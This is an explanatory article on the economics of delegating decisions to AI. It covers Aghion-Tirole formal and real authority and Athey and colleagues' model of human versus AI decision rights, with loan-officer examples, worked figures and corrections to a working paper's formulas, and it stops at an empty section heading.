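# Whether Organisations Restrict Delegation to More Capable AI, and What Delegation Does to Human Effort and Skill

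## What does it mean for an organisation to delegate a decision to AI?

In the economics of organisations, delegation means that the party who owns a decision lets someone else make it. Economists call the owner the principal and the employee who works on the owner's behalf the agent. Shareholders delegate to a board, a chief executive to division managers, and a bank to its loan officers. An organisation with an AI system can also let the AI make a choice that an employee used to make. The employee may work harder or less hard in response, which accounts for most of the difficulty of the subject.

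When a lender to small businesses uses AI in its loan decisions, the lender is the principal, its loan officer is the agent, and the AI is a scoring system that estimates from data whether an applicant will repay. The *decision right* is the recognised power to approve or refuse the loan. *Effort* is the attention the officer gives to the application, which takes time and energy. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes officers at BancaMia, a Colombian bank, who might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting tables at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Only the officer who counted can verify the figure, so the bank cannot fully observe the effort behind it. Pay can still influence that effort. In an experiment with commercial bank loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that strong performance incentives led to more screening effort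 and more profitable lending.

*Skill* is what the officer can do without the AI. *Judgement* is the part of skill used to tell a good loan from a bad one, which includes knowing when to reject the AI's recommendation.

### Degrees of delegation

The lender can delegate more or less of the decision to the AI. At the lowest degree, the AI gives the officer a score, and the officer approves or refuses the loan. At the next degree, the AI decides, and the loans it approves go through unless the officer stops them. At the highest degree, the AI decides alone.

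*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a lender in Zhejiang, China, that has delegated loan decisions to AI to varying degrees. Officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system handled every application without human involvement from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has recommended whether to approve each application, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer makes the final decision after an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

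The middle degree resembles an older arrangement between people, which Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call contingent delegation. A subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the action later at a cost, so the superior steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost. For a lender, the right to object to a loan is therefore worth much more before the money goes out than after.

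Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out a finer scale of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable system consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. A lender with a better scoring system therefore still has to decide how much of the lending decision to delegate to it.

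### Formal and real authority

The person whom the rules name as decision-maker may also not be the one who controls the outcome. Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior who has the right to reverse any proposal will still accept it if the subordinate knows much more and their interests do not conflict too sharply, because choosing without the subordinate's information could easily lead to a worse decision. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

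An officer who signs off a score without looking into the application is in much the same position as that superior. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that its clients made the actual decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it already counts as a decision.

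The formal arrangement at the Chinese lender is similar: the AI gives a score and a person makes the final decision. But the officers hold most of the real authority. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit that following the AI's recommendations would have produced. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

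Real authority stays with the person only if their approval is substantive. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), this requires that the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming ceremonial. Aghion and Tirole describe two common pressures that add to this risk. A superior with too many subordinates has little time to learn about each one's work, and a superior with an urgent decision makes only a cursory check. An officer who must clear a hundred scored files by evening faces both pressures.

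Control over the options matters too. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. If the AI forwards only the applications it rates highly, the officer has no say over the rest. TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin on human oversight, lists as a wrong assumption the idea that having a human supervisor means there is no automated decision-making.

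### Why the power to overrule discourages investigation

Aghion and Tirole's main result concerns how this affects effort. In their model there are several possible projects, and at first nobody knows which is which. For the lender, these might be different loans to the same applicant, with refusal as the safe default. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's is worth *b* to the agent. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal receives α*B* on average; if the principal's goes ahead, the agent receives β*b*. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure congruence, or how closely the two parties' interests align. A loan officer's interests can differ from the lender's for many reasons. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed less profit when they had personal connections to the borrower or lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans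 approved.

The agent investigates and learns the value of every project with probability *e*. This places a personal burden *g*(*e*) on the agent, which rises more and more steeply as *e* increases. The principal learns the same values with probability *E*.

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. With probability *E* the principal is informed and imposes its own favourite, whatever the agent has found out. Only in the remaining cases does the agent's proposal go through. The agent's expected payoff is

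*E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*),

and the agent adds effort until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost:

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

The factor (1 − *E*) reduces the agent's incentive to look for information. If the principal is informed four times out of five, four-fifths of the agent's discoveries do not affect the decision.

Now suppose the agent holds formal authority. An informed agent always gets the favourite project, and an uninformed one falls back on the principal's suggestion, if there is one. The condition becomes

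(1 − β*E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

Because β is below 1 whenever interests differ, the left side is larger, so the agent puts in more effort when it has authority. With *b* = 1, β = 0.5, *E* = 0.6 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, the agent's chance of becoming informed is 0.4 when the principal has authority and 0.7 when the agent does.

Delegation increases the agent's initiative, but the principal loses some control. When both sides are informed, the agent's favourite wins and the principal receives α*B* instead of *B*. Suppose *E* stays at 0.6 and the principal's own costs are ignored. If α is 0.8, the principal earns 0.728*B* by keeping authority and 0.740*B* by delegating it, so the extra initiative slightly outweighs the loss of control. If α is 0.6, the figures are 0.696*B* and 0.600*B*, and the principal should keep the decision.

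An informed principal cannot simply promise not to interfere, because the principal gains by breaking the promise and the agent knows it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior can build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. They also show that taking on too many subordinates can serve as a commitment, since an overloaded superior cannot look into everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe the paradox that a principal may do better by remaining uninformed. They consider the reverse arrangement, in which a person supervises a strategic AI, but the paradox also applies to the loan officer. A scoring system that reads every file at almost no cost removes the protection that the lender's ignorance used to give the officer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority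 to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, build on this substitution of AI for the principal's own investigation.

The result does not cover every kind of oversight. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes the agent behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Something similar may have happened at BancaMia, where Paravisini and Schoar randomly varied whether the bank's credit committees received a computed score. Committees that received one spent more time on each application and left over 40% fewer undecided. In one version, members had to reach an interim decision before the score appeared. Three-quarters of the gain in decisions came at that stage, so new information cannot explain that part. Members apparently worked harder because they expected a score, perhaps to look like good evaluators. Because the committees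 kept the authority to decide, the trial provides evidence about AI that advises but little about AI that can overrule.

### If the AI chooses better, why withhold the decision?

In some settings, AI plainly makes better decisions than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The gap was widest on risky and complex loans, where one might have hoped human judgement would be most useful. Given these results, leaving the decision with a person seems hard to justify.

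According to the incentive argument, such a comparison takes the officer's effort as given. An AI that is right more often than the officer will still fail on some applications, such as those where repayment depends on family support or on the circumstances of an old lawsuit. The lender needs the officer as a *fallback* for these, the person who does the task when the AI cannot. Officers who expect the AI to settle most cases have less reason to investigate any of them, and they cannot always tell beforehand which ones will need them. Athey said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) that a firm might therefore "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention". The argument weakens as the AI gets closer to being always right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who is almost always informed should keep the decision,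 because the agent's initiative then adds very little.

A lender may also keep its officers in charge for reasons that have nothing to do with their effort:

- **Law.** Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions for contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, requires that supervisors of a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output. That category includes credit assessments of natural persons, as the leasing federation notes in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law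 firm's summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
- **Liability.** A firm may want a named person to answer for a bad decision. That person may end up carrying responsibility for an outcome they could not meaningfully control, a danger that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out.
- **Security.** Feng and colleagues cite scams and leaks of private information among the possible harms from autonomous systems. A lender could reasonably keep a system that reads customers' files away from the power to release money.
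- **Distrust.** Managers may doubt that the AI is better, or that it pursues their objectives. Park's concern is that commercial models carry priorities set by the vendor, which the firm using them can neither see nor renegotiate.
- **Cost.** Training an AI well enough to replace people may take more data than the decision is worth, as Stanford HAI observes.

The Chinese lender brought its officers back for a different reason. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging high rates, and it rejected so many applicants that the business stopped growing as the company wanted. Chen and colleagues attribute the officers' return to this problem, not to a wish to keep people attentive.

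So the fact that a person must approve a decision is very little evidence of why the organisation requires it. The incentive explanation differs from the others because it could justify restricting delegation even to an AI that the principal trusts, can afford and may lawfully use. But showing in a model that restriction can benefit the principal doesn't establish that effort and skill fall in practice. The claim that firms restrict delegation for this reason is also separate and needs its own evidence.

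### Effort today and skill over years

Effort and skill also need separate treatment because they change at different speeds. The officer chooses how much effort to make on each application, so if the lender hands back the decision, the officer immediately has a reason to investigate. Skill builds through practice and can fade without it, so handing back the decision cannot restore it right away. Either can exist without the other, so an attentive officer may still be unable to recognise a bad loan.

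Aghion and Tirole's basic model is about effort. They count acquiring human capital among the agent's private benefits, so a wish to learn can motivate investigation, but the agent makes one decision and nothing learned carries over to another. An argument about skill has to cover a longer period, because the lender would accept worse decisions now to have better officers later. It also has to distinguish *deskilling*, where an experienced officer loses an ability, from *never-skilling*, where a recruit fails to acquire it because the AI did the work that would have taught it.

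Not every firm has to develop its own skilled staff. When the Chinese lender brought officers back after about two and a half years of automated lending, it hired new people rather than those who had made its decisions before 2021. A firm that can hire people with good judgement when it needs them has less reason to preserve that judgement in-house, at least while other employers are still training people.

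## When would a firm leave the decision with a person although the AI is more reliable?

Athey and colleagues slightly change Aghion and Tirole's model by replacing the principal's investigation with an AI that costs nothing to run, and ask whether the firm should give the decision right to the AI or to the employee. One of their examples is a self-driving truck whose driver might speed or detour to a friend's town for lunch. Another is software that screens job applicants for a hiring manager who might discriminate by race or gender. In both cases the AI's choices suit the firm better, but the person knows things the AI doesn't, such as how to get past unusual roadworks or what an applicant is like beyond the CV.

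### How the model works

The model covers a single decision and keeps Aghion and Tirole's payoffs. The lender's favourite loan is worth *B* to the lender and β*b* to the officer, and the officer's favourite is worth α*B* to the lender and *b* to the officer. Refusing the applicant is worth zero to both, and some other loans are so bad that neither would pick a loan without knowing its payoffs.

The officer again finds out which loan is which with probability *e*, at a personal cost *g*(*e*). The AI does so with probability *E*, which everyone knows. Events then follow in this order:

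1. The firm gives the decision right to the officer or to the AI.
2. The officer chooses how much effort to make.
3. Whichever of the two lacks the decision right reports its findings to the other. The other can verify the report, so a false one is impossible, though the officer could leave something out.
4. The holder of the decision right chooses a loan.

Under human authority, an officer who has found the answer picks the officer's favourite. Otherwise the officer accepts the AI's suggestion, if there is one, and refuses the applicant if there is none. The two payoffs are

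firm: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

officer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*).

Under AI authority, the firm gets its favourite whenever the AI finds the answer, and the officer's findings count only when the AI fails:

firm: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

officer: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

These payoffs lead to Aghion and Tirole's effort conditions, with the AI in the superior's place:

human authority: (1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

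AI authority: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

The resulting efforts are *e*(H) and *e*(AI). As before, *e*(H) is larger whenever β is below 1. A more reliable AI reduces effort under both arrangements, because even an officer with the decision right can fall back on the AI's suggestion.

To compare the firm's two payoffs, subtract *EB*, what the AI would earn alone, from each. The remainder is what the officer adds: (α − *E*)*e*(H)*B* under human authority and (1 − *E*)α*e*(AI)*B* under AI authority. The firm should therefore give the decision to the AI when

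(1 − *E*)α·*e*(AI) ≥ (α − *E*)·*e*(H).

The factor (α − *E*) appears because an officer with the right to decide replaces an AI suggestion worth *E* on average with a loan worth α. If *E* is at least α, that replacement gains the firm nothing, however hard the officer works, so the AI should always decide. If α is 1, the firm loses nothing when the officer chooses, so it should leave the decision with the officer at every *E* below 1, as long as the officer dislikes the AI's choice enough to work harder when given the right to decide.

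### A worked example

Let *B* = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2. Effort is then 0.8(1 − 0.5*E*) under human authority and 0.8(1 − *E*) under AI authority.

| AI finds the answer (*E*) | Officer's effort, human authority | Officer's effort, AI authority | Firm's payoff, human authority | Firm's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.768 | 0.715 |
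| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.848 | 0.829 |
| 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.929 | 0.952 |

In the second row, the firm does better to leave the decision with the officer, even though the AI finds the answer 80% of the time and the officer 48%. In the 20% of cases where the AI fails, an officer with the decision right has the answer 48% of the time instead of 16%, which adds 0.058 to the firm's payoff. In the 38% of cases where both have the answer, the officer's favourite replaces the firm's, and the firm loses 0.1 each time, or 0.038 overall. The firm's net gain is 0.019.

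The two arrangements are equally good at *E* = 0.875. The AI finds the answer more often than the officer once *E* passes about 0.57, so between 0.57 and 0.875 the firm withholds the decision from an AI that is both more reliable than the officer and better aligned with the firm. The benefit of withholding it is modest, falling from about 0.056 at the bottom of that range to zero at the top, when the best possible loan is worth 1.

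The result is also sensitive to how the two parties' interests differ. With this cost function the arrangements break even at

*E* = (2α − 1 − αβ)/(α − β),

and the officer should hold the decision at some level of *E* only if α is greater than 1/(2 − β). If α falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the break-even point drops from 0.875 to 0.67. If α is 2/3 or less, the AI should always decide. Raising β weakens the case too. With α and β both at 0.9, the AI should decide at every *E*, because an officer who is nearly as happy with the AI's choice won't work much harder for the right to override it. The case for human authority is therefore strongest where the disagreement is lopsided, so that the firm hardly minds the officer's choice but the officer strongly minds the firm's. The size of *b* makes no difference to the break-even point, since it scales both efforts equally.

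### An error in the working paper's formula

How much the officer's effort responds to incentives matters as well. To show this, Athey and colleagues use the cost function *g*(*e*) = *e*^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where a higher γ means that effort responds less. The marginal cost is *e*^γ, so the ratio of the two efforts is

*e*(H)/*e*(AI) = ((1 − *E*β)/(1 − *E*))^(1/γ).

The NBER working paper of January 2020 has this fraction upside down and raises it to the power γ instead of 1/γ. It concludes that the AI should decide as long as γ is not too high. The correct formula instead favours AI authority when γ is high, because the officer's effort then barely responds to being given the decision, and the firm would give up control for very little extra effort.

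In the example with *E* = 0.8, the firm should choose the officer when γ is 1 and the AI once γ exceeds about 1.9. At γ = 3, the firm earns 0.898 with the AI in charge and 0.878 with the officer.

Under the working paper's formula, the AI would also decide whenever γ is 1, which contradicts the payoffs derived for γ = 1 in the paper's next section. The error does not affect the effort conditions or the general allocation rule. The abstract of the version that Athey and colleagues published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* makes only the general point that a firm is more likely to give the person authority when it wants the person's effort, which agrees with the corrected formula.

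### What if the officer can wait for the AI?

In this model, the officer chooses effort before learning whether the AI has found the answer. The argument for human authority depends heavily on this order.

Suppose the AI has the right to decide and reports first. If it finds the answer, the officer has nothing to do. If it fails, the officer knows the case now depends on them alone and works as hard as if there were no AI, which in the example means an effort of 0.8. At *E* = 0.8 the firm earns 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.944, compared with 0.848 from human authority under the original timing. Giving the officer the right to decide would now reduce the payoff to 0.912. The officer would work equally hard after a failure, but would also investigate after a success, just to replace the firm's favourite loan with another. So if people can see the AI's failures in time to act on them, the firm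 has no reason in this model to withhold the decision from the AI.

People often can't save their effort for the cases the AI gets wrong. A truck driver who starts paying attention after the AI has missed an obstacle is too late. A loan officer usually has time to investigate after receiving a score, but seldom gets a reliable warning that it is wrong for this applicant.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this intermediate situation in *Does AI Help or Harm?* A person sees AI advice that shifts their beliefs without settling the question, decides how much more to investigate, and then acts. Chen et al. measure the quality of the final action and leave out the effort of investigating, which an employer often cannot see. They assume that the effort an investigation takes equals the amount by which it is expected to reduce uncertainty. They prove that when there are only two possibilities, such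 as "will repay" and "won't repay", advice never lowers the average quality of the action. The person may investigate less, but the advice makes up for it.

Advice can do harm when there are three possibilities. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients at low risk, −3 for the 60% whom it would harm, and 3 for the 10% who are severely ill. Suppose the effort of investigating is measured by the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A doctor without AI then investigates enough to treat about 44% of the low-risk patients, 1% of those whom treatment would harm, and 86% of the severely ill. The average result is 0.36 per patient.

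Now suppose an AI identifies every severe patient perfectly, and the doctor treats them all. Treatment would slightly help one in three of the remaining patients and harm the other two. Investigating these patients takes the same effort as before but is no longer worthwhile for the doctor, who therefore treats none of them. The average result falls to 0.30. The doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted, but a hospital that cares only about treatment decisions is worse off.

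The doctor holds the decision right throughout this example, so keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the person will investigate, even when the AI answers its question without error.

### An AI with the wrong objective

In Athey and colleagues' basic model, an AI that finds the answer always picks the project the firm prefers. In practice, they point out, the firm has to define its objectives and put them into a form a machine can use. They therefore also consider an AI that sometimes recommends a project that is worse for both the firm and the person.

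This can reverse the allocation even when the AI is very reliable in the narrow sense of finding an answer. Take *E* = 0.95, where the example gave the decision to the AI. Suppose that one in five of its answers is a loan worth only 0.5 to the firm and a quarter of *b* to the officer, and that the firm cannot tell which ones. AI authority now earns 0.857 and human authority 0.876. The AI's answers are worth less, and the officer works slightly harder to avoid having to rely on them. (Athey and colleagues consider whether a firm might even introduce such a bias on purpose.)

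A different problem arises if the AI learns its objective from the employees. Athey told Miller (2020) that if hiring managers prefer people who look like them, an AI trained on their past decisions will probably learn the same preference, and the managers will be content with it. In the model, such an AI recommends the person's favourite. The person then has little reason to investigate, because leaving the matter to the AI gives the same result. With *E* = 0.8, effort under human authority falls from 0.48 to 0.16, and the firm earns 0.749 instead of 0.848. Changing who decides would not help, since the AI and the person would make the same choice. The firm would have to retrain the AI on data that reflect the firm's aims.

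### Can the firm find out how reliable the AI is?

The allocation rule depends on *E*, which both the firm and the officer know in the model. A firm that is slightly wrong about *E* loses little. For example, if it estimates *E* at 0.8 when the true value is 0.9, it wrongly leaves the decision with the officer instead of the AI and loses 0.007.

The officer's mistakes can do more harm, because they affect effort directly. Suppose the AI finds the answer 60% of the time but the officer believes it does so 80% of the time. The firm loses 0.058 from this overconfidence under AI authority and 0.024 under human authority. An officer with the decision right responds less to beliefs about the AI, because the AI's success brings that officer only β*b*. Human authority therefore partly protects the firm against the officer's overconfidence in the AI, a benefit the basic model leaves out.

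De Véricourt and Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that experience may not correct such mistakes. They model a person who supervises a machine over a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person has an opinion on each case, sees the machine's recommendation and makes the best choice for that patient. The person also wants to learn whether the machine is the better judge, but can check whether its recommendation was right only in cases where they decide to act. If a doctor orders no biopsy, nobody learns whether the patient needed one.

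A doctor who trusts the machine and follows its advice learns which of its alarms were correct and which were false, but its correct all-clears never count in its favour because no biopsy confirms them. If few patients need a biopsy, even a good machine produces enough false alarms to wear down the doctor's trust, and the doctor eventually goes back to personal judgement. The doctor then sees how the machine did on every case that led to a biopsy, including those where it advised against one. The better machine does well in that comparison, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under these conditions the doctor's belief moves back and forth forever, so the doctor keeps going back to overruling a machine that is better.

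Suppose the better type of machine catches 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others, while the worse type catches 80% and raises a false alarm for 20%. By their formula, the endless cycle then occurs if fewer than about 40% of patients need a biopsy. If more than about 60% need one, the danger is that the doctor trusts a worse machine. Its correct alarms accumulate quickly, so the doctor may become permanently convinced that it is the better type.

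A lender has a similar problem because it learns whether an applicant will repay only by "acting", which here means granting the loan. If most applicants would repay, the lender is at more risk of trusting a poor scoring system than of doubting a good one.

According to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), people who regularly override an algorithm are not necessarily averse to algorithms. They may never have had the chance to learn that the algorithm was better. The paper also proves that people always learn whether the machine is better if they act on their own judgement alone and record the machine's recommendation alongside. A firm that is unsure about its AI might therefore leave decisions with people for a trial period, whatever the effect on their effort. The firm would give up the AI's help during the trial in exchange for a fair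 comparison.

### Can the firm keep its promise not to overrule?

In the model, the firm allocates the decision right before the officer does any work, and that allocation is binding. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that no firm can bind itself in this way, because formal authority stays with the boss, who can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can only promise not to interfere, and that promise is credible only if the boss has more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it.

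A firm using AI would be tempted to break its promise to leave the decision with the officer. In the example with *E* = 0.8, the officer and the AI both have the answer in 38% of cases. In each of these, the officer has already made the effort, the manager can see the AI's recommendation, and overruling the officer would gain the firm 0.1. If the firm did this every time and the officer did not expect it, the firm would earn 0.886 instead of 0.848. But officers would soon expect to be overruled. Their effort would then fall to 0.16 and the firm's payoff to 0.829, the same levels as if the firm had openly given the decision to the AI.

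Suppose the same firm and officer face a long series of such decisions, and the officer never trusts the firm again after it breaks its word once. Breaking the promise gains the firm 0.1 now but loses it 0.019 on every later decision. The firm keeps its word only if it values a payoff on the next decision at 84% or more of the same payoff today. This threshold is about 65% when *E* is 0.6 and about 94% when *E* is 0.85. So as the AI improves, the promise becomes harder to keep while it is still worth making, and an impatient firm will lose the benefit of human authority well before *E* reaches 0.875. High staff turnover would make this problem worse, since an officer who expects to leave soon has little reason to care about the firm's reputation.

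A firm could make the promise more credible by sending the AI's recommendation only to the officer, since a manager who never sees it cannot use it to overrule the officer. But the firm would lose an easy way to check the officer's work, so this arrangement suits decisions where the officer's interests are already close to the firm's.

In *An Incomplete Contract Approach to Authority in Organizations for Choice and Execution*, Ishihara and Miura find that a binding transfer of authority and an informal promise of it can lead to substantially different results even without a conflict of interest. This can happen when the parties want the same project but have different private information about which one is promising.

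Authority matters so much here partly because, in the model, the firm cannot pay for effort. If it could reward investigation directly, it would depend less on a promise of authority that it may be unable to keep.

### What if the person also has to carry out the decision?

The officer in Athey and colleagues' model has no further role once someone has chosen a loan, but many employees still have work to do after a decision. A salesperson has to sell the product someone else has selected, and a loan officer may have to keep in touch with the borrower and collect the payments. People tend to put less effort into a plan they would not have chosen, so the firm may have a reason to let them choose, apart from any effect on how much they investigate.

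In the original model, an AI that never picks the wrong loan (*E* = 1) should certainly decide. This can change if the model also includes how well officers carry out each choice. Suppose they succeed 95% of the time with their own choices and 85% of the time with the AI's. The officer's favourite is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the firm, and the AI's choice is worth 0.85, so the firm does slightly better if the officer decides. Improving the AI's choices could not change this, because the loss occurs when officers carry them out.

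Itoh and Morita (2025), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, reach a similar conclusion about human managers. They divide a decision into investigation, choice and execution, and make the employee responsible for investigation and execution. A manager may gain by letting the employee make the choice too, no matter how competent the manager is or how unlikely it is that their interests match. In Athey and colleagues' model, by contrast, the firm gives the decision to the AI if the AI is reliable enough or the employee is misaligned enough.

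An earlier paper by the same economists, *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2023), models the mechanism in more detail. In the model, a project succeeds only if it suits the circumstances and the employee carries it out. The employee learns the cost of carrying it out after the project is chosen, and goes ahead if that cost is less than the chance that the project is suitable multiplied by the personal benefit of success. The cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the project has an even chance of being suitable, an employee who would gain 0.6 from its success goes ahead 30% of the time, and one who would gain 0.2 goes ahead 10% of the time.

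The employee's wish to carry out the project also affects how they investigate it. Someone who may have to do the work wants to know whether it is likely to succeed, especially if it is a personal favourite. Itoh and Morita find that the manager should always keep the choice unless the employee both investigates and executes the project, in which case delegating it can be better.

The finding that investigation alone is never enough seems to contradict Athey and colleagues, whose model has an employee who only investigates. Much of the difference comes from what uninformed people do in each model. In Athey and colleagues' model, choosing blindly is so risky that an officer with neither information nor a suggestion from the AI refuses the loan and gains nothing. In Itoh and Morita's, an uninformed decision-maker picks their favourite option. Having the decision right therefore makes being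 uninformed less of a problem for them, which reduces their incentive to investigate. Itoh and Morita cite an earlier result by Che and Kartik (2009), in which this effect is strong enough that delegation is never worthwhile. A lender therefore has less to gain from giving officers authority if they would approve a loan on a hunch than if they would refuse when in doubt.

In the 2023 model, delegation is also worthwhile only in narrow circumstances. The manager must favour one project so strongly that moderately good evidence against it would not change the decision, while the employee would act on that evidence. The employee then investigates harder when given the decision, because the findings can affect the choice. Itoh and Morita also describe a case with poor information and a less biased manager, but its conditions cannot all hold at once. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, delegation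 is worthwhile only if the manager's bias is less than 1.04 times the employee's. But the case also requires a manager who ignores the evidence, and that manager's bias must be at least 2.25 times the employee's.

This limits how far the 2023 model supports restricting AI. Its argument about investigation concerns a manager who ignores the officer's findings, so it mostly does not apply to an AI that takes them into account. Its argument about execution still applies, because an officer may neglect a loan the AI chose as easily as one a manager chose.

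Economists also disagree about how pay affects the argument. Itoh and Morita describe a model by Zábojník (2002) in which even a better-informed manager may let the worker choose the project, because a worker who chose it needs less extra pay to carry it out well. In another model they describe, by Bester and Krähmer (2008), the need to pay for good execution counts against letting the worker choose. Workers cannot be made to pay for failure in either model, so the different conclusions come from other details. Ishihara and Miura find that when the employee must carry out the decision, the firm can even do best by giving the decision to whichever side has less precise information.

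The 2025 paper makes testable predictions. Delegation should be more common where the same person has discretion over both investigation and execution, and less common where the two sides have better opportunities to compromise. If the first prediction applies to AI, a lender that pays out and collects loans automatically has less reason to leave the decision with its loan officers than one whose officers look after borrowers for years.

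## Could the firm weaken the AI or pay for effort instead?

Instead of giving officers the decision right, the firm could get more effort from them by using a weaker AI, so that they rely on it less, or by leaving the AI in charge and paying officers for good results.

### Why a more reliable AI can lower the firm's payoff

In Athey and colleagues' model, a more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off, even though the AI costs nothing. Raising *E* gives the firm the AI's suggestion more often when the officer has found nothing, but it also reduces the officer's effort. The firm loses if the harm from lower effort exceeds that gain.

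Take the earlier example again, with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and the officer deciding. The firm's payoff is then

0.72 − 0.16*E* + 0.4*E*².

With no AI, the officer finds the answer 80% of the time and the firm's payoff is 0.72. An AI with *E* = 0.2 lowers the officer's success rate to 72%, which reduces the payoff by 0.072. The AI finds the answer in only a fifth of the cases the officer misses, which adds 0.056, so the payoff falls to 0.704. The payoff returns to 0.72 only at *E* = 0.4. If the AI holds the right to decide, the payoff at *E* = 0.2 is lower still, at about 0.65, and doesn't return to 0.72 until *E* reaches about 0.61.

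A firm whose best available AI has an *E* of 0.3 should therefore do without it. But if the AI is good, the firm does better to leave the decision with a human than to weaken the AI. At *E* = 0.8, the firm earns 0.848 if a human has authority and 0.829 if the AI does. Halving the AI's reliability would reduce earnings to 0.72, no better than having no AI.

With any cost function in the family that Athey and colleagues use, and *b* no greater than 1, the firm does best with either the strongest AI it can get or none. The AI contributes only when it has an answer and the officer doesn't. Both become more likely as *E* rises, so each improvement is worth more than the last.

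Whether "none" is ever the right choice depends on how good officers are without help. When they keep the decision, the AI has to exceed

*E* = α − (1 − *b*)/(β*b*)

to be worth having. With this cost function, *b* is also the officer's chance of finding the answer unaided. If that chance is 0.9, the AI needs an *E* of about 0.68. If it is below about 0.69, any AI helps.

### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI by who decides and by whether the firm wants the AI to be as good as possible.

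| | Firm wants a better AI | Firm wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides** | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| **Person decides** | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

*Replacement AI* is so reliable that the firm trains it to eventually replace people. This may take repeated experiments, because the firm's existing data may not be good enough. *Augmentation AI* is weaker and supports well-aligned staff who hardly change their effort in response to it, so every improvement in the AI is a gain.

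*Unreliable AI* suits a firm whose staff are too poorly aligned with it to be given the decision, but whose effort still matters when the AI fails. If that effort responds strongly to the AI, the firm may prefer an AI that fails more often than necessary. The category has limited use because, with the family of cost functions above, the firm would weaken such an AI until it always failed.

*Antagonistic AI* leaves the decision with the person but makes suggestions the person dislikes. Suppose *E* is 0.6 and the AI always suggests a loan worth 0.9 to the firm and only a tenth of *b* to the officer, instead of the firm's favourite loan. The officer now has more to lose by finding nothing, so effort rises from 0.56 to 0.75 and the firm's payoff from 0.768 to 0.811. If the disliked loan were worth less than about 0.61 to the firm, the firm would do better with honest suggestions.

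Two formulas in this part of the working paper need correcting. If a biased suggestion is worth a share α′ of *B* to the firm and β′ of *b* to the officer, the payoffs imply that a little bias helps when

(β − β′)*b*(α − *E*) > (1 − (1 − β*E*)*b*)(1 − α′).

The paper's footnote omits the β before *E* and adds a factor of α on the right. The paper also gives the advantage of AI authority as (1 − α)(1 − 2*E*)*B*, but this is the difference between the slopes of the two payoff curves when β is 1. It doesn't show which arrangement gives the firm the higher payoff.

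Antagonistic AI has practical problems too. The firm has to keep the AI antagonistic even after the officer has tried and failed, when it would rather have the AI's best suggestion. The model also assumes that the officer never quits, which a firm cannot rely on if its software is designed to irritate staff.

### When a more capable AI lowers output

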